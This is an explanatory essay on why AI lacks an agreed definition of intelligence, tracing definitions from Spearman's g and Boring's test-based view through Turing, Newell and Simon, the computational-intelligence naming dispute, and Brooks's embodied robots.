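# Why AI Has No Agreed Definition of Intelligence, and How That Affects Comparisons Between Systems

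## What psychology and early AI meant by intelligence, 1904 to 1976

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do what takes intelligence in people, but it has no agreed definition of intelligence. AI researchers have used the word to mean a good score on a test, the manipulation of symbols, success across many tasks, quick learning from little experience, and what a body and its surroundings accomplish together. They took the word from psychology, where its meaning had already been disputed for decades. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers competing definitions from both fields. The choice of definition determines which machines count as intelligent and which of two machines counts as more intelligent.

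Two researchers can call different machines intelligent without either making a mistake. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon credited programs that play games and solve puzzles with "some measure of intelligent action". Edwin Boring of Harvard wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. A psychologist who accepts Boring's definition has no grounds for calling a chess program of 1975 intelligent, because it cannot take the test, but does have grounds for calling ChatGPT intelligent. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a paper on AI and law, reports that ChatGPT scored 155 on the verbal part of an IQ test in the spring of 2023, though it doubts that the score shows intelligence. Newell and Simon and the psychologist each apply their own definition correctly, so their disagreement about the chess program is about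 what the word "intelligent" means.

### Constructs, operational definitions and validity

Intelligence is a construct, which means that researchers cannot observe it directly and must infer it from behaviour or test scores. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922), written when the American public was worrying about the results of the army's intelligence tests, Walter Lippmann warned readers not to take such a test for a foot rule or a pair of scales just because it yields numbers. People had learned to isolate length in anything from soldiers to bricks, but nobody had isolated intelligence in that way.

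One possible solution is an operational definition, which identifies a property with the procedure for measuring it. Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko's *Applied Intelligence* uses love as an example. Students asked to define love talk about feelings, but an operational definition would count how many times a day one person thinks about another. This is appealing because two people counting from the same diary would get the same number. But that number might not measure love, since people also think often about others they don't love, such as their creditors.

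Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. Another Lippmann article, *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), illustrates the problem. Lippmann imagined a committee of sports experts told to devise a test that takes no more than an hour and measures a man's athletic capacity for his whole career. If the committee chose a sprint, a jump and a throw, anyone with a stopwatch and a tape measure could score them exactly, but the scores would not show whether the total measures athletic capacity in swimmers and golfers as well as in sprinters.

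*Making Intelligence* (2022), a comparison of IQ tests with machine learning benchmarks, sets out several kinds of evidence that researchers use to judge whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. They ask whether the tasks follow from a coherent theory of the property (content validity) and whether the scores agree with those from accepted tests (convergent validity). They also ask whether the scores correlate with things outside the test that should accompany the property, such as a sporting career in the case of athletic ability (predictive validity), and whether the measure supports interesting hypotheses (hypothesis validity). Agreement with accepted tests is weak evidence when all of those tests share a fault. Sternberg and colleagues complain that psychologists usually rely on it anyway, so a test that measures something new looks less valid because it correlates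 less with the old tests.

Showing that an IQ test gives consistent results is easier than showing that it measures intelligence. Arthur Jensen, in *The g Factor* (1998), put the reliability of typical IQ tests at .90 to .95 on a scale where 1 means no measurement error, compared with about .50 for blood pressure. But measuring skulls with a tape would also give consistent numbers, and nobody now treats skull size as a measure of intelligence.

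### Spearman's general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. This pattern is the best-known evidence that IQ tests measure more than skill at their own questions. Other testers had found it before the British psychologist Charles Spearman described it in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). Spearman concluded that the tasks share a general factor, which psychologists still call *g*.

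In its simplest form the model splits a person's score on a test into two parts:

score = *a* × *g* + *s*

Here *g* is the person's level on the common factor, *a* is the weight of that factor in this particular test, and *s* is everything specific to the test, including error. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another and with *g*, and all quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their weights. Tests with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. Factor analysis reverses this reasoning. A statistician starts with a table of correlations and looks for the smallest set of factors that would produce it. One factor is seldom enough. Vocabulary, general information and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more closely with one another than with arithmetic. In Jensen's account, the usual result has three tiers, with many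 narrow abilities at the bottom, six to eight broad ones above them, and *g* at the top.

The same arithmetic explains why a mixed set of questions can measure the common factor. The variance of a total score (the spread of scores across people) is the sum of the variances of the single items plus twice the sum of their covariances, the amounts by which pairs of items vary together. A test of 30 items has 30 variances but 435 covariances. Even when the items in each pair have little in common, the covariances soon outweigh the variances as items are added. Jensen gives ratios between 10 to 1 and 20 to 1 for standard tests, so what is peculiar to each item has little effect on the total score.

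The positive correlations are well established, but they don't identify the common factor, and a single general ability is only one explanation for them. Process overlap theory, a more recent alternative, holds that every test question draws on several mental processes, some specific and some widely used. Scores would then correlate because the questions share some of these processes, even if no single ability underlies them all.

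A second limit, which matters more for machines, is that Spearman's factor describes differences among people. Computing it requires correlations across a population, so nobody can extract *g* from one person or one program. For this reason, Jensen wanted to keep the word "intelligence" for the processes that all normal members of a species share, such as attention, learning and memory. In that usage, all healthy humans have the same intelligence, and *g* refers to something else. People who are fast at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but a pocket calculator is faster than any of them and has no vocabulary. Inferring a machine's general ability from its score on one task therefore relies on a correlation that psychologists established in humans and that someone would have to establish again for machines.

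Later psychologists divided the general factor. Raymond Cattell, who published a test of the idea in 1963, distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill gained through learning. A puzzle with abstract shapes mainly tests fluid intelligence, while a vocabulary test mainly measures crystallized intelligence. The two are fairly closely related in people, who use reasoning to acquire knowledge. A machine that has processed much of everything in print may have them in very different proportions. *Defining Intelligence*, which compares how psychologists and computer scientists use the word, makes a related distinction. It found that the evidence it reviewed supported "artificial achievement and expertise" better than artificial intelligence.

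### The symposia of 1921 and 1986

Spearman had a way to measure intelligence but no definition of it, and his colleagues had not agreed on one either. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked fourteen leading American psychologists what they thought intelligence was. Lewis Terman called it "the power to think abstractly". Edward Thorndike called it "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". Others described it as the capacity for knowledge, or as adjusting to one's surroundings. Jensen counted fourteen definitions that had little in common. Spearman, who had not taken part, wrote in 1927 that the word had become "a mere vocal sound", with so many meanings that it had none.

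Sternberg and colleagues read the same fourteen answers more favourably and found two themes in several of them, learning from experience and adapting to the environment. The two readings are compatible, because the psychologists had roughly the same thing in mind but disagreed about its boundaries. Thorndike said much the same in his own contribution. He expected people who sort human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and temperament to agree in about ninety per cent of cases, but very seldom once they tried to make the division absolute.

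Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with a larger panel, which Jensen counts as twenty-five experts and EBSCO's research guide as twenty-four. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) reports that learning and adaptation came up again, and that the panel put a new emphasis on metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. Interest had also moved from testing in schools towards how people process information. But the editors concluded that "substantial disagreement on a single definition still abounds", and Jensen's impression was that the experts agreed on the less critical points.

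The definitions overlapped for sixty-five years, but the terms they shared were too broad to specify what intelligence is. Even a bacterium adapts to its environment. Psychologists who use the word "learning" may mean either how much someone has learned or how fast they learn, and these two measures can rank the same people in opposite orders.

Jensen proposed dropping the word from scientific psychology, as chemists had dropped phlogiston, and studying separate abilities and their correlations instead. James Flynn, in an exchange that Cambridge University Press published as *Can We Define Intelligence?* (2016), called this a mistake. He wanted a two-level definition, with exact, measurable concepts on one level so that rival theories could be tested on questions such as who does well at school. Experts also agree more today than Jensen's verdict suggests. Since the mid-1990s, most have accepted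 a description, quoted in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, of intelligence as a "very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly. This list helps people recognise intelligence, but it doesn't weight the abilities, so it cannot settle which of two systems is more intelligent when one reasons better and the other learns faster.

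### Boring's starting point

Boring's sentence was an attempt to continue the work regardless. *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) appeared in the *New Republic*, which had printed Lippmann's attacks, and Boring's argument in it is more careful than the slogan. He observed that people differ widely on an intelligence test, keep roughly the same score when they retake it, and rank in approximately the same order on a different test. He concluded that intelligence "as a measurable capacity" must at the start mean the capacity to do well in such a test. He called the definition narrow, wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, and meant to keep the definition only until further observation allowed a wider one.

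Boring used correlation to widen the definition. If skill at a job correlates imperfectly with test scores, the job draws partly on intelligence and partly on a special ability. He compared intelligence to power in physics, and a special ability to the machine that uses the power. Some competent army surgeons scored low on the army's tests. In his view, they had the necessary knowledge and skill but had taken longer to acquire them.

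Sternberg and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the definition is circular. Psychologists built the tests to measure intelligence, so the tests cannot also define it. Terman had already warned, in his contribution to the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale. This objection is only partly fair to Boring, who offered a convention for naming what the tests had found and made no claim about its nature. The second objection is stronger. If old tests set the standard for new ones, nobody can discover that the old tests were wrong. Boring's promise to extend the definition depends on researchers looking beyond the tests, which the definition does not require them to do.

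*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014), a paper on testing artificial agents, proposes stating a formal definition first, debating whether it captures the property being tested, and only then deriving tests from it. The paper notes that psychologists have often worked in the opposite order, deriving the concept from the test.

Boring's definition still has supporters in AI. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers it as a candidate for machines because it has been scientifically fruitful for humans, and some of that fruitfulness is expected to carry over. Human IQ scores correlate strongly with success at school, which makes them useful in practice.

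Boring's reasoning gives grounds for doubting that ChatGPT's score shows it is intelligent, even though his slogan supports that conclusion. He held that no test measures pure intelligence, because every task also calls on some special ability, and that the special abilities cancel out only when a battery of different tasks goes into one total. ChatGPT's 155 came from the verbal part alone. Boring also wrote that an animal in a maze shows a special ability along with the common factor, and that its performance is no test of intelligence until someone has shown by correlation that it is.

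### Turing, Dartmouth, and Newell and Simon

The founders of AI needed a definition of intelligence before psychologists had agreed on one. IQ tests compare people, who all have minds of the same general kind, but the founders wanted to know whether a computer could be called intelligent at all.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing did not try to define "machine" and "think", but replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He wrote that if the words meant whatever people commonly use them to mean, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he called absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, an online history of the paper, Turing predicted that by the end of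 the century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying a machine with about a billion bits of memory after five minutes.

Typing removes voice and appearance from the comparison, and the interrogator never looks inside the machine. The interrogator judges only behaviour, through a written conversation that can cover almost any subject. Turing allowed that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and lose, so losing the game proves little. He also never meant the game as a measuring instrument. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend, remembered that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with enjoyment, partly as "propaganda" to persuade people that computers were capable of behaviour they would have to accept as intelligent.

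Five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought funding for the meeting that gave the field its name. They wanted ten men for two months and expected a significant advance on at least one of their problems. They based the study on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Their working definition of the problem was making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human behaved that way. A similar definition was still in use in 1971, when Nils Nilsson, quoted in a list of definitions at the University at Buffalo, described the goal as machines that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence".

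The Dartmouth wording comes close to what Turing had refused to do, because its standard is what people would call intelligent, and that varies from place to place. Among the examples Sternberg and Kaufman collected, Chinese students in one study regarded memory for facts as important to intelligence, while Australian students thought it trivial. A machine that recites an encyclopedia would therefore seem intelligent to the Chinese students but not to the Australian ones. In Zimbabwe the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially in dealings with other people. The Dartmouth wording has another weakness even where people agree. They call fast calculation intelligent in a human because it usually comes with other abilities, but a machine can calculate quickly without having them.

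In a 1975 lecture, published in March 1976, Newell and Simon argued that anything that acts intelligently must contain a physical symbol system. Such a system has symbols, which are physical patterns of any kind, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions, so its collection of expressions changes over time.

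Two relations, designation and interpretation, make a symbol system more than a way of rearranging marks. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. In a chess program, a stored record of the knight's position designates the knight, because the program uses the record to choose its next move. A stored instruction to list the knight's moves designates a process, and the program interprets the instruction by producing the list. Newell and Simon also require, among other things, that expressions stay the same until something changes them and that the system can hold a practically unlimited number of them. General-purpose computers come very close to meeting all these conditions.

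The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. "General intelligent action" has the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system behaves in a way that suits its ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

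They insisted that this was an empirical claim that could be false. As evidence for sufficiency, they cited twenty years of programs, including the General Problem Solver and chess programs that had progressed from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. As evidence for necessity, they cited psychology, where researchers had recorded people thinking aloud over problems and written symbol-processing programs that reproduced the steps. They also counted the lack of any equally specific rival theory as evidence. This last argument is the weakest, because it shows little more than the state of research in 1975. Necessity is also easier to refute than sufficiency. A single generally intelligent system without symbols would refute necessity, but a failed program cannot refute sufficiency, because its builders may have organised it badly.

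How much the hypothesis claims depends on what counts as a symbol. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* describes a loose reading on which the zeros and ones in a computer's memory qualify. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau objected that if symbols are no different from signals, sufficiency "is a given" for anyone who is not a dualist or a mystic. On the loose reading, the hypothesis is only that intelligence can run on a digital computer. Newell and Simon claimed more, writing that their hypothesis makes a specific assertion about the architecture of intelligent systems.

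Turing judged a machine's intelligence by its conversation, McCarthy and colleagues by whether people would call the same behaviour intelligent in a human, and Newell and Simon by how the machine works. A chess program of 1975 loses Turing's game because it cannot answer questions about other subjects, such as the weather. It meets the Dartmouth definition, at least while it is playing, because people call good chess intelligent in a human. For Newell and Simon, it has the right kind of machinery and shows intelligence within chess, but not general intelligence.

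The three accounts are not quite direct rivals, because Newell and Simon offered symbol manipulation as an explanation of intelligence, not a definition. They measured intelligence by a system's ability to achieve stated ends in the face of difficulties, and thought observers could recognise it by its effects. If a machine without symbols in their sense acted sensibly in every situation that people can handle, then by their own standard they would have to call it intelligent and give up the hypothesis. Someone who treated the hypothesis as a definition would call the same machine unintelligent, however it behaved.

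## Computational intelligence and its disputed relation to AI, 1984 to 2016

Newell and Simon's hypothesis largely excluded machines that compute with raw numbers and contain no symbols in their sense. By the late 1980s many engineers were building such machines and wanted a name that would distinguish their work from AI. They chose "computational intelligence" (CI), which some AI researchers already used as another name for AI. Later writers have described CI as part of AI, as a separate field alongside it, or as a broader field that includes it. Each can be right, because they define CI differently.

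### An AI journal and an engineers' congress

Nick Cercone and Gordon McCalla seem to have coined the term "computational intelligence", which they used as the name of a journal they founded in Canada. Włodzisław Duch, in *What is Computational Intelligence and what could it become?* (2007), dates the journal to 1984, although its first issue is marked February 1985. The journal covered logic, planning, language understanding and other standard AI topics, and Duch calls it "good old-fashioned AI in disguise". The editors wrote in the first issue that the name seemed "short enough to be catchy". In a 2016 retrospective on the dispute in *IEEE Systems, Man, & Cybernetics Magazine*, James Bezdek, who had later given the term its best-known technical meaning, praised them for admitting this.

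Engineers came to the same name in a different way. In 1987 the IEEE, the largest professional body for electrical engineers, set up a committee on neural networks, which became a council in 1990. Robert Marks, the council's first president, writes in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots* (2010) that it extended its field to two other families of methods in 1991.

A neural network consists of simple units that add up weighted inputs and pass on the result, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. A fuzzy system reasons with statements that can be partly true, such as "the room is warm", and gives each a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Evolutionary computation keeps a population of candidate solutions, then repeatedly selects the better ones, recombines them and changes them at random.

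The council planned a joint congress for all three under the title "World Congress on Intelligent Systems". Zurada, Marks and Robinson (1994) explain in the preface to the congress volume that "intelligent systems" already had a specific meaning in AI that did not match the programme. Bezdek therefore suggested "computational intelligence" instead. The council adopted the new title in June 1992 and held the congress at Walt Disney World in 1994. According to Marks, nobody had used the term for the three methods together before that year.

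Marks later gave Mind Matters (2022) another reason for the name. He said that people associated AI with rule-based systems, and that neural network researchers needed distance from it after a quarrel between the two camps. In his account, the quarrel led Marvin Minsky, a signatory of the Dartmouth proposal, and Seymour Papert to write *Perceptrons*, a book critical of neural networks.

The council, which renamed itself the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society in 2003, defined its field by listing methods. Its 1991 text covers "biologically and linguistically motivated computational paradigms" and names neural networks, connectionist systems, genetic algorithms, evolutionary programming, fuzzy systems, and hybrids of these. The word "linguistically" covers fuzzy systems, which work with words such as "warm" and do not imitate any organism. The society was still using almost the same text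 in 2015.

A list settles whether a named method belongs, but it doesn't explain why the methods belong together or whether a new one should be added. Bezdek quotes an explanation from Walter Karplus, the council's president in 1996, who said that CI "substitutes intensive computation for insight into how the system works" and that classical control theorists had shunned all three methods. That rejection explains why the three groups allied, but it has nothing to do with intelligence.

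### Bezdek's levels and criteria

Bezdek's own definition came out of a worry about neural networks. In the abstract of his 1992 paper, which Bezdek reprinted in 1998, he wrote that a "feeding frenzy" was driving some of the research, with too little attention to whether the methods were stable, robust or fast enough for use. He also objected to what he called "seductive semantics", words such as "neural" whose everyday meaning promises more than the evidence supports. To replace them he sorted systems into three levels, which he called the ABCs and set out again in the 2016 retrospect:

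- Biological systems are organic. They work on what the senses deliver, together with human knowledge.
- Artificial systems are man-made. They work on sensor data together with "knowledge tidbits", pieces of human knowledge that someone has put into the system.
- Computational systems consist of mathematics and man-made machines. They work on sensor data alone, in numerical form.

At each level he distinguished neural networks, pattern recognition (the search for structure in data) and intelligence. At the biological level, the brain is the neural network and the mind is the intelligence. A program that sorts X-ray images only by the brightness of their pixels does computational pattern recognition. If its builders add a radiologist's rule about where tumours usually grow, the program moves up to the artificial level. Under this scheme, most so-called artificial neural networks are computational,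 because they contain no such rules.

Bezdek turned the lowest level into a test in *What is computational intelligence?* (1994). To pass, a system must work only on low-level numerical data, have a component for recognising patterns, and not use "knowledge in the AI sense". It must also begin to show adaptivity, fault tolerance, and speed and error rates close to a human's. The first three conditions concern how a system works and the other four how well it performs, so a system with the right design can still fail if it recognises patterns poorly.

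He drew the levels as nested sets, with CI inside AI and AI inside biological intelligence, and he wanted readers to take the nesting literally. This is hard to do because his own table defines AI as CI plus knowledge tidbits, which makes CI a component of AI rather than a kind of AI. A network without tidbits lacks what distinguishes AI in the table, yet the diagram counts it as AI. Placing AI inside biological intelligence is even harder to read as a classification, since it would make every AI program an example of organic intelligence. The scheme makes more sense as a claim about functions, in which each level can do what the level below does and something more.

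### Separate fields, or one field with two names

Marks tried to settle the matter by counting entries in INSPEC, a database of physics and engineering literature. Zurada, Marks and Robinson's *Introduction* to the congress volume reports that his searches in July 1993 found 28,166 entries for AI and 21,307 for CI, and that only 14 per cent of the AI entries also counted as CI. That is about 3,900 entries, less than a fifth of the CI total. If CI were simply part of AI, all the CI entries should have counted as AI. Patents overlapped more, with a third in both categories.

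The result depends heavily on the search words. An entry counted as AI if it contained a phrase such as "artificial intelligence" or "expert system", and as CI if it contained one such as "neural network", "fuzzy" or "genetic algorithm". Marks therefore measured how often researchers used both vocabularies, which is weak evidence about whether they studied different things. His figures also raise a doubt about CI itself, because in them fuzzy systems were closer to AI than to neural networks, another part of CI. Of the fuzzy entries, 22 per cent were also about expert systems, which apply rules taken from human experts and were AI's most successful product at the time, while only 12 per cent were also about neural networks.

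Zurada and colleagues accepted that neural networks are artificial and, in some sense, intelligent. They therefore counted the networks as "artificial intelligence" in lower case, but not as "Artificial Intelligence" with capitals, by which they meant the established field. They could call their view compatible with Bezdek's because he was comparing kinds of system, while they were comparing research communities.

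David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel used the term for the whole of AI in their textbook *Computational Intelligence* (1998). They defined CI as the study of the design of intelligent agents. They acknowledged that "artificial intelligence" was the established name, but thought it confusing and proposed to replace it. Duch, who quotes them, replies that the change created even greater confusion, because the engineers' congress had already given the new name to other methods. He also complains that the book defines the field broadly but then treats intelligence only as logical reasoning and doesn't address how a system gets its symbols from perception.

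AI researchers also contributed to the separation. In a 2005 passage that Duch also quotes, Mackworth recalled that AI had established itself by "vigorously attacking and excluding apparent pretenders to the throne of intelligence". These included neural networks, pattern recognition and even probability theory. He wrote that AI could now be more tolerant and concentrate on problems instead of tools.

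### Duch's survey and his definition by problems

Duch tried to work out what people meant by CI by comparing the topics covered in journals and books with "computational intelligence" in their titles. Most of the journals listed neural, fuzzy and evolutionary methods. Some added wavelets, chaos and fractals, while others moved towards classical AI by including agents and reasoning. For historical reasons, the journals accepted Bayesian networks and support vector machines, a statistical method of classification, but left out numerical optimisation and first-order logic. Five new journals with the phrase in their titles had appeared within a year.

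The books were no more consistent. Amit Konar's devoted a chapter to defining CI, which it did by adding more and more methods to the core. It still missed kernel methods, which include support vector machines, although any large CI conference of the time had papers on them. Duch concluded that CI was "more a bag of tricks than a solid branch of science". The journal descriptions show people extending the name to whatever was in fashion. Such descriptions are partly advertising, so they are a poor guide to what researchers achieved, but they are good evidence of how people used the name.

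Duch's remedy was to define the field by its problems, just as physics is defined by its study of nature and not by its instruments. He proposed that CI is the branch of computer science "studying problems for which there are no effective computational algorithms". Some problems qualify because nobody can write down the steps for solving them, such as recognising a friend's face in a crowd. Others, such as finding the shortest round trip through many cities, qualify because they are NP-hard, which in practice means that every known exact method can take impossibly long on large cases. People and animals cope with both kinds of problem every day.

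Duch then divided these problems by the mental functions they require. Most of the CI community worked on lower functions, such as perception, recognising objects and controlling movement. AI researchers used search and symbols to approach higher functions, such as reasoning, planning and understanding language. This makes AI the part of CI that deals with higher cognition, the reverse of Bezdek's arrangement. Duch thought the boundary need not last. In his view, AI researchers had misread Newell and Simon, whose physical symbols could also be complex patterns of brain activity. He thought methods developed for perception might one day solve reasoning problems.

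This definition admits any method that works, so a new method raises no question of membership. It also allowed Duch to ask what goal the non-AI part of CI had, comparable to the one Turing's game had given AI. A panel at the 1998 congress in Anchorage had proposed the goal of an artificial rat that could survive in a hostile environment. The definition's weakness is that it depends on the state of knowledge. If someone finds an effective algorithm for a problem, the problem leaves the field, and a program that solves it stops being an example of CI although the program has not changed.

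### Adaptation as the criterion

Russell Eberhart, another former president of the IEEE council, thought that a single property could replace both the list and Bezdek's conditions. In a 1996 book, he and his co-authors called adaptation the best word for what computationally intelligent systems do, and said it was not much of a stretch to treat "adaptation" and "computational intelligence" as synonyms. David Fogel, a specialist in evolutionary computation, had criticised Bezdek's definition in 1995, arguing that any definition containing the word "intelligence" had to include adaptation. He particularly had evolutionary adaptation in mind.

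Neural networks and evolutionary algorithms both adapt, which is relevant to intelligence. A network in training changes its weights in response to its errors, and an evolutionary algorithm changes its population in response to success and failure. Psychologists asked to define intelligence in 1921 and 1986 also repeatedly mentioned adaptation. But bacteria adapt too, so adaptation is too broad a criterion on its own, in psychology as well as in computing. It also fits fuzzy systems badly, because many of them run for years on fixed rules, although some hybrids use a neural network's training method to adjust what counts as "warm". Bezdek's 1994 list included adaptivity, but only as one of seven conditions.

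### Three programs under five definitions

Two ordinary programs show how far the definitions diverge. The first is a chess program that looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions by rules its programmers wrote (a queen is worth nine pawns, an exposed king is bad) and picks the move with the best outcome. The second is a neural network that has learned to read handwritten digits from thousands of labelled images.

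The remaining program is a fuzzy controller for a fan. Suppose it has two rules: if the room is warm, run the fan at 50 per cent, and if the room is hot and humid, run it at 90 per cent. In an example from IEEE's *Computational intelligence*, 25°C is "warm" to degree 0.7 and "hot" to degree 0.2. A common way to handle "and" is to take the lower value, so if the air is "humid" to degree 0.6, the second rule applies with strength 0.2. Weighting each speed by the strength of its rule gives (0.7 × 50 + 0.2 × 90) / 0.9, or about 59 per cent.

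| Definition of CI | Relation to AI | Chess program | Fuzzy controller | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of intelligent agents (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel) | Same field | Yes | Only if a fan control counts as an intelligent agent | Only as part of an agent |
| Numerical data, pattern recognition, no knowledge (Bezdek) | CI inside AI | No | No | Yes, if it performs well enough |
| List of methods (IEEE society) | Separate fields, according to Marks | No | Yes | Yes |
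| Adaptation (Eberhart) | Not part of the criterion | No | No | Yes, while it is training |
| Problems without effective algorithms (Duch) | AI inside CI | Yes, in the AI part | Only if no simpler exact method works | Yes |

Duch used the chess program to argue against the list. It plays better than any human, yet the list excludes it because it relies on heuristic search. The neural network comes closest to general acceptance, but it fits Eberhart's criterion of adaptation awkwardly. Once its builders fix the weights and put it to use, it no longer adapts, even though it reads digits exactly as well as before.

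The fuzzy controller is the most awkward case, because fuzzy systems are one of the three methods for which the engineers adopted the name "computational intelligence". IEEE's page *Computational Intelligence* recommends such controllers as a way to encode human operators' rules of thumb. Those rules are knowledge in the AI sense, and Bezdek's criteria exclude systems that use such knowledge. Bezdek was the founding editor of the IEEE's journal on fuzzy systems, so he can hardly have meant to exclude fuzzy systems altogether. His speciality was clustering, which finds groups in numerical data without rules from an expert, and a fuzzy clustering program can meet his criteria.

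### Bezdek's retrospect and the society's present wording

By 2016 Bezdek considered the debate about CI and AI "pretty moot", though he still believed CI was a subset of AI. He agreed with a 2009 survey by Bart Craenen and A. E. Eiben that the border between the two was fading. AI textbooks gave plenty of space to neural, fuzzy and evolutionary methods, and at least one CI journal listed symbolic AI among its subjects. Craenen and Eiben also found no commonly accepted definition of CI, and they wanted to add quantum computing and DNA computing to the field.

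Bezdek explained the success of the name by a turf war and by marketing. Engineers were disappointed with AI, which had set its goals too high, and they needed new words to sell papers, grant proposals and products. The dates support his explanation, because neural networks go back to 1943, evolutionary computation to 1954 and fuzzy sets to 1965, so the name did not mark the discovery of a new kind of system. He saw no harm in this and compared it to renaming a baseball stadium, where the game stays the same. But he also admitted that if a professor claimed 35 years of work in CI, outsiders would have little idea what the professor did. This is a problem because a field's name, unlike a stadium's, should indicate what people do there. Bezdek ended by saying that his view of what CI means was only his opinion.

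The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society has since moved closer to AI. In *AI by Any Other Name*, its president Jim Keller (2022) recalled that when he first taught AI he "knew" it meant systems of discrete symbols, and wrote that what counts as AI now depends on whom one asks and when. The minutes of the society's *AdCom Meeting, June 4, 2023* (2023) record a unanimous vote for a new field of interest. It keeps neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and fuzzy systems, and adds swarm intelligence (methods modelled on flocks and ant colonies), cognitive systems, rule-based systems, "nature and brain inspired knowledge representation" and "artificially intelligent systems, in which these paradigms are contained". The society's description of CI now includes knowledge and rules, which Bezdek had used to mark where CI stops.

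The older wording is still in use, for example on IEEE's *Computer Intelligence Society Chapter* page for New Zealand, and the roboticist Metin Sitti has extended the term further to cover everything an agent's "brain" computes. The IEEE's two introductions to the subject also classify it differently. The page that recommends fuzzy controllers calls CI a branch of computer science and engineering and contrasts it with classical AI, while the page with the temperature example calls it "a branch of artificial intelligence".

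## Embodied intelligence and the work a body can do, 1986 to 2017

AI and CI researchers disagreed about which programs count as intelligent, but both groups looked for the intelligence in the program. From the mid-1980s, some roboticists argued that the program is only part of the explanation, because much intelligent behaviour depends on how a body fits its surroundings. Their field is called embodied intelligence, and one of its standard examples is a machine that walks much like a person without any program.

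### Brooks's objection to symbolic AI

Rodney Brooks began building mobile robots at MIT in 1984. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he objected to a design he called sense-model-plan-act. Earlier robots had followed this design, including Shakey, which researchers at SRI in California built in the late 1960s. Shakey sensed the room, built a model of it, planned a path using only that model, and then moved.

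One practical complaint was that these robots "operated excruciatingly slowly", even with the most powerful computers available and in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing moved. They spent most of their computing time on perception and model-building. The Cart, a similar robot at Stanford, lost track of its position when shadows shifted with the sun.

Brooks also doubted that the symbols in such systems meant anything to the systems themselves. He thought the symbols referred to things only in the minds of the programmers, since the programs dealt with nothing outside their own models. He held that "the world is its own best model," so he wanted a robot to keep checking its sensors instead of relying on an internal model.

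Brooks blamed old hardware for part of the problem. In 1948 Turing had considered giving a machine cameras, microphones and a way to move around, but he preferred to begin with games and codebreaking because they need little contact with the outside world. Brooks thought researchers later mistook technical compromises like this for principles.

### How the layered robots worked

Brooks published his alternative, the subsumption architecture, in 1986. The designer builds the controller in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. In Allen, the first of these robots, the lowest layer used sonar to keep the robot away from people and obstacles. A higher layer chose a destination and steered the robot towards it, while the lower one went on avoiding collisions. The layers run at the same time and consist of simple units that send one another small numbers.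 If two behaviours send the motors conflicting commands, a rule determines which one takes effect. No part of the robot holds a complete model of the room or controls all the other parts.

The second robot, Herbert, fetched soda cans. Its behaviours sent one another no messages, and it kept no information for longer than three seconds. It worked like this:

1. A laser scanner found an object shaped like a can, and the robot drove until its arm was in front of it.
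2. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started the arm once the wheels had stopped.
3. Sensors on the arm located the can and guided the hand until it had a finger on each side.
4. The can interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close.
5. The arm pulled back. With the fingers now around a can, the robot followed a different set of rules for turning at doorways, which took it back to its starting point.

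Herbert started each step when it sensed a result of the previous one. If a person put a can in its hand, the hand closed and the arm pulled back as usual, although the robot had not looked for that can. Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times, but Brooks mentions only one "finale" in which it did the whole task from start to finish. The architecture was also hard to extend. Upper layers interfere with the workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low layer can force the designer to redo the entire controller.

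Brooks declined to define intelligence formally. He called it "the sort of stuff that humans do, pretty much all the time" and wrote that it is "in the eye of the observer". The robot Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps but did neither. This is good evidence that a robot can look purposeful without the internal machinery an observer would expect. It is much weaker evidence against Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which concerns general intelligence, because Herbert only fetched cans. Brooks believed his approach would eventually account for human intelligence too, but called that an empirical question.

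He denied that he ruled out representations. Toto, another robot from his laboratory, built a map of landmarks such as walls and corridors and used it to navigate. The map consisted of many small units that together computed the route, with no central program to read it.

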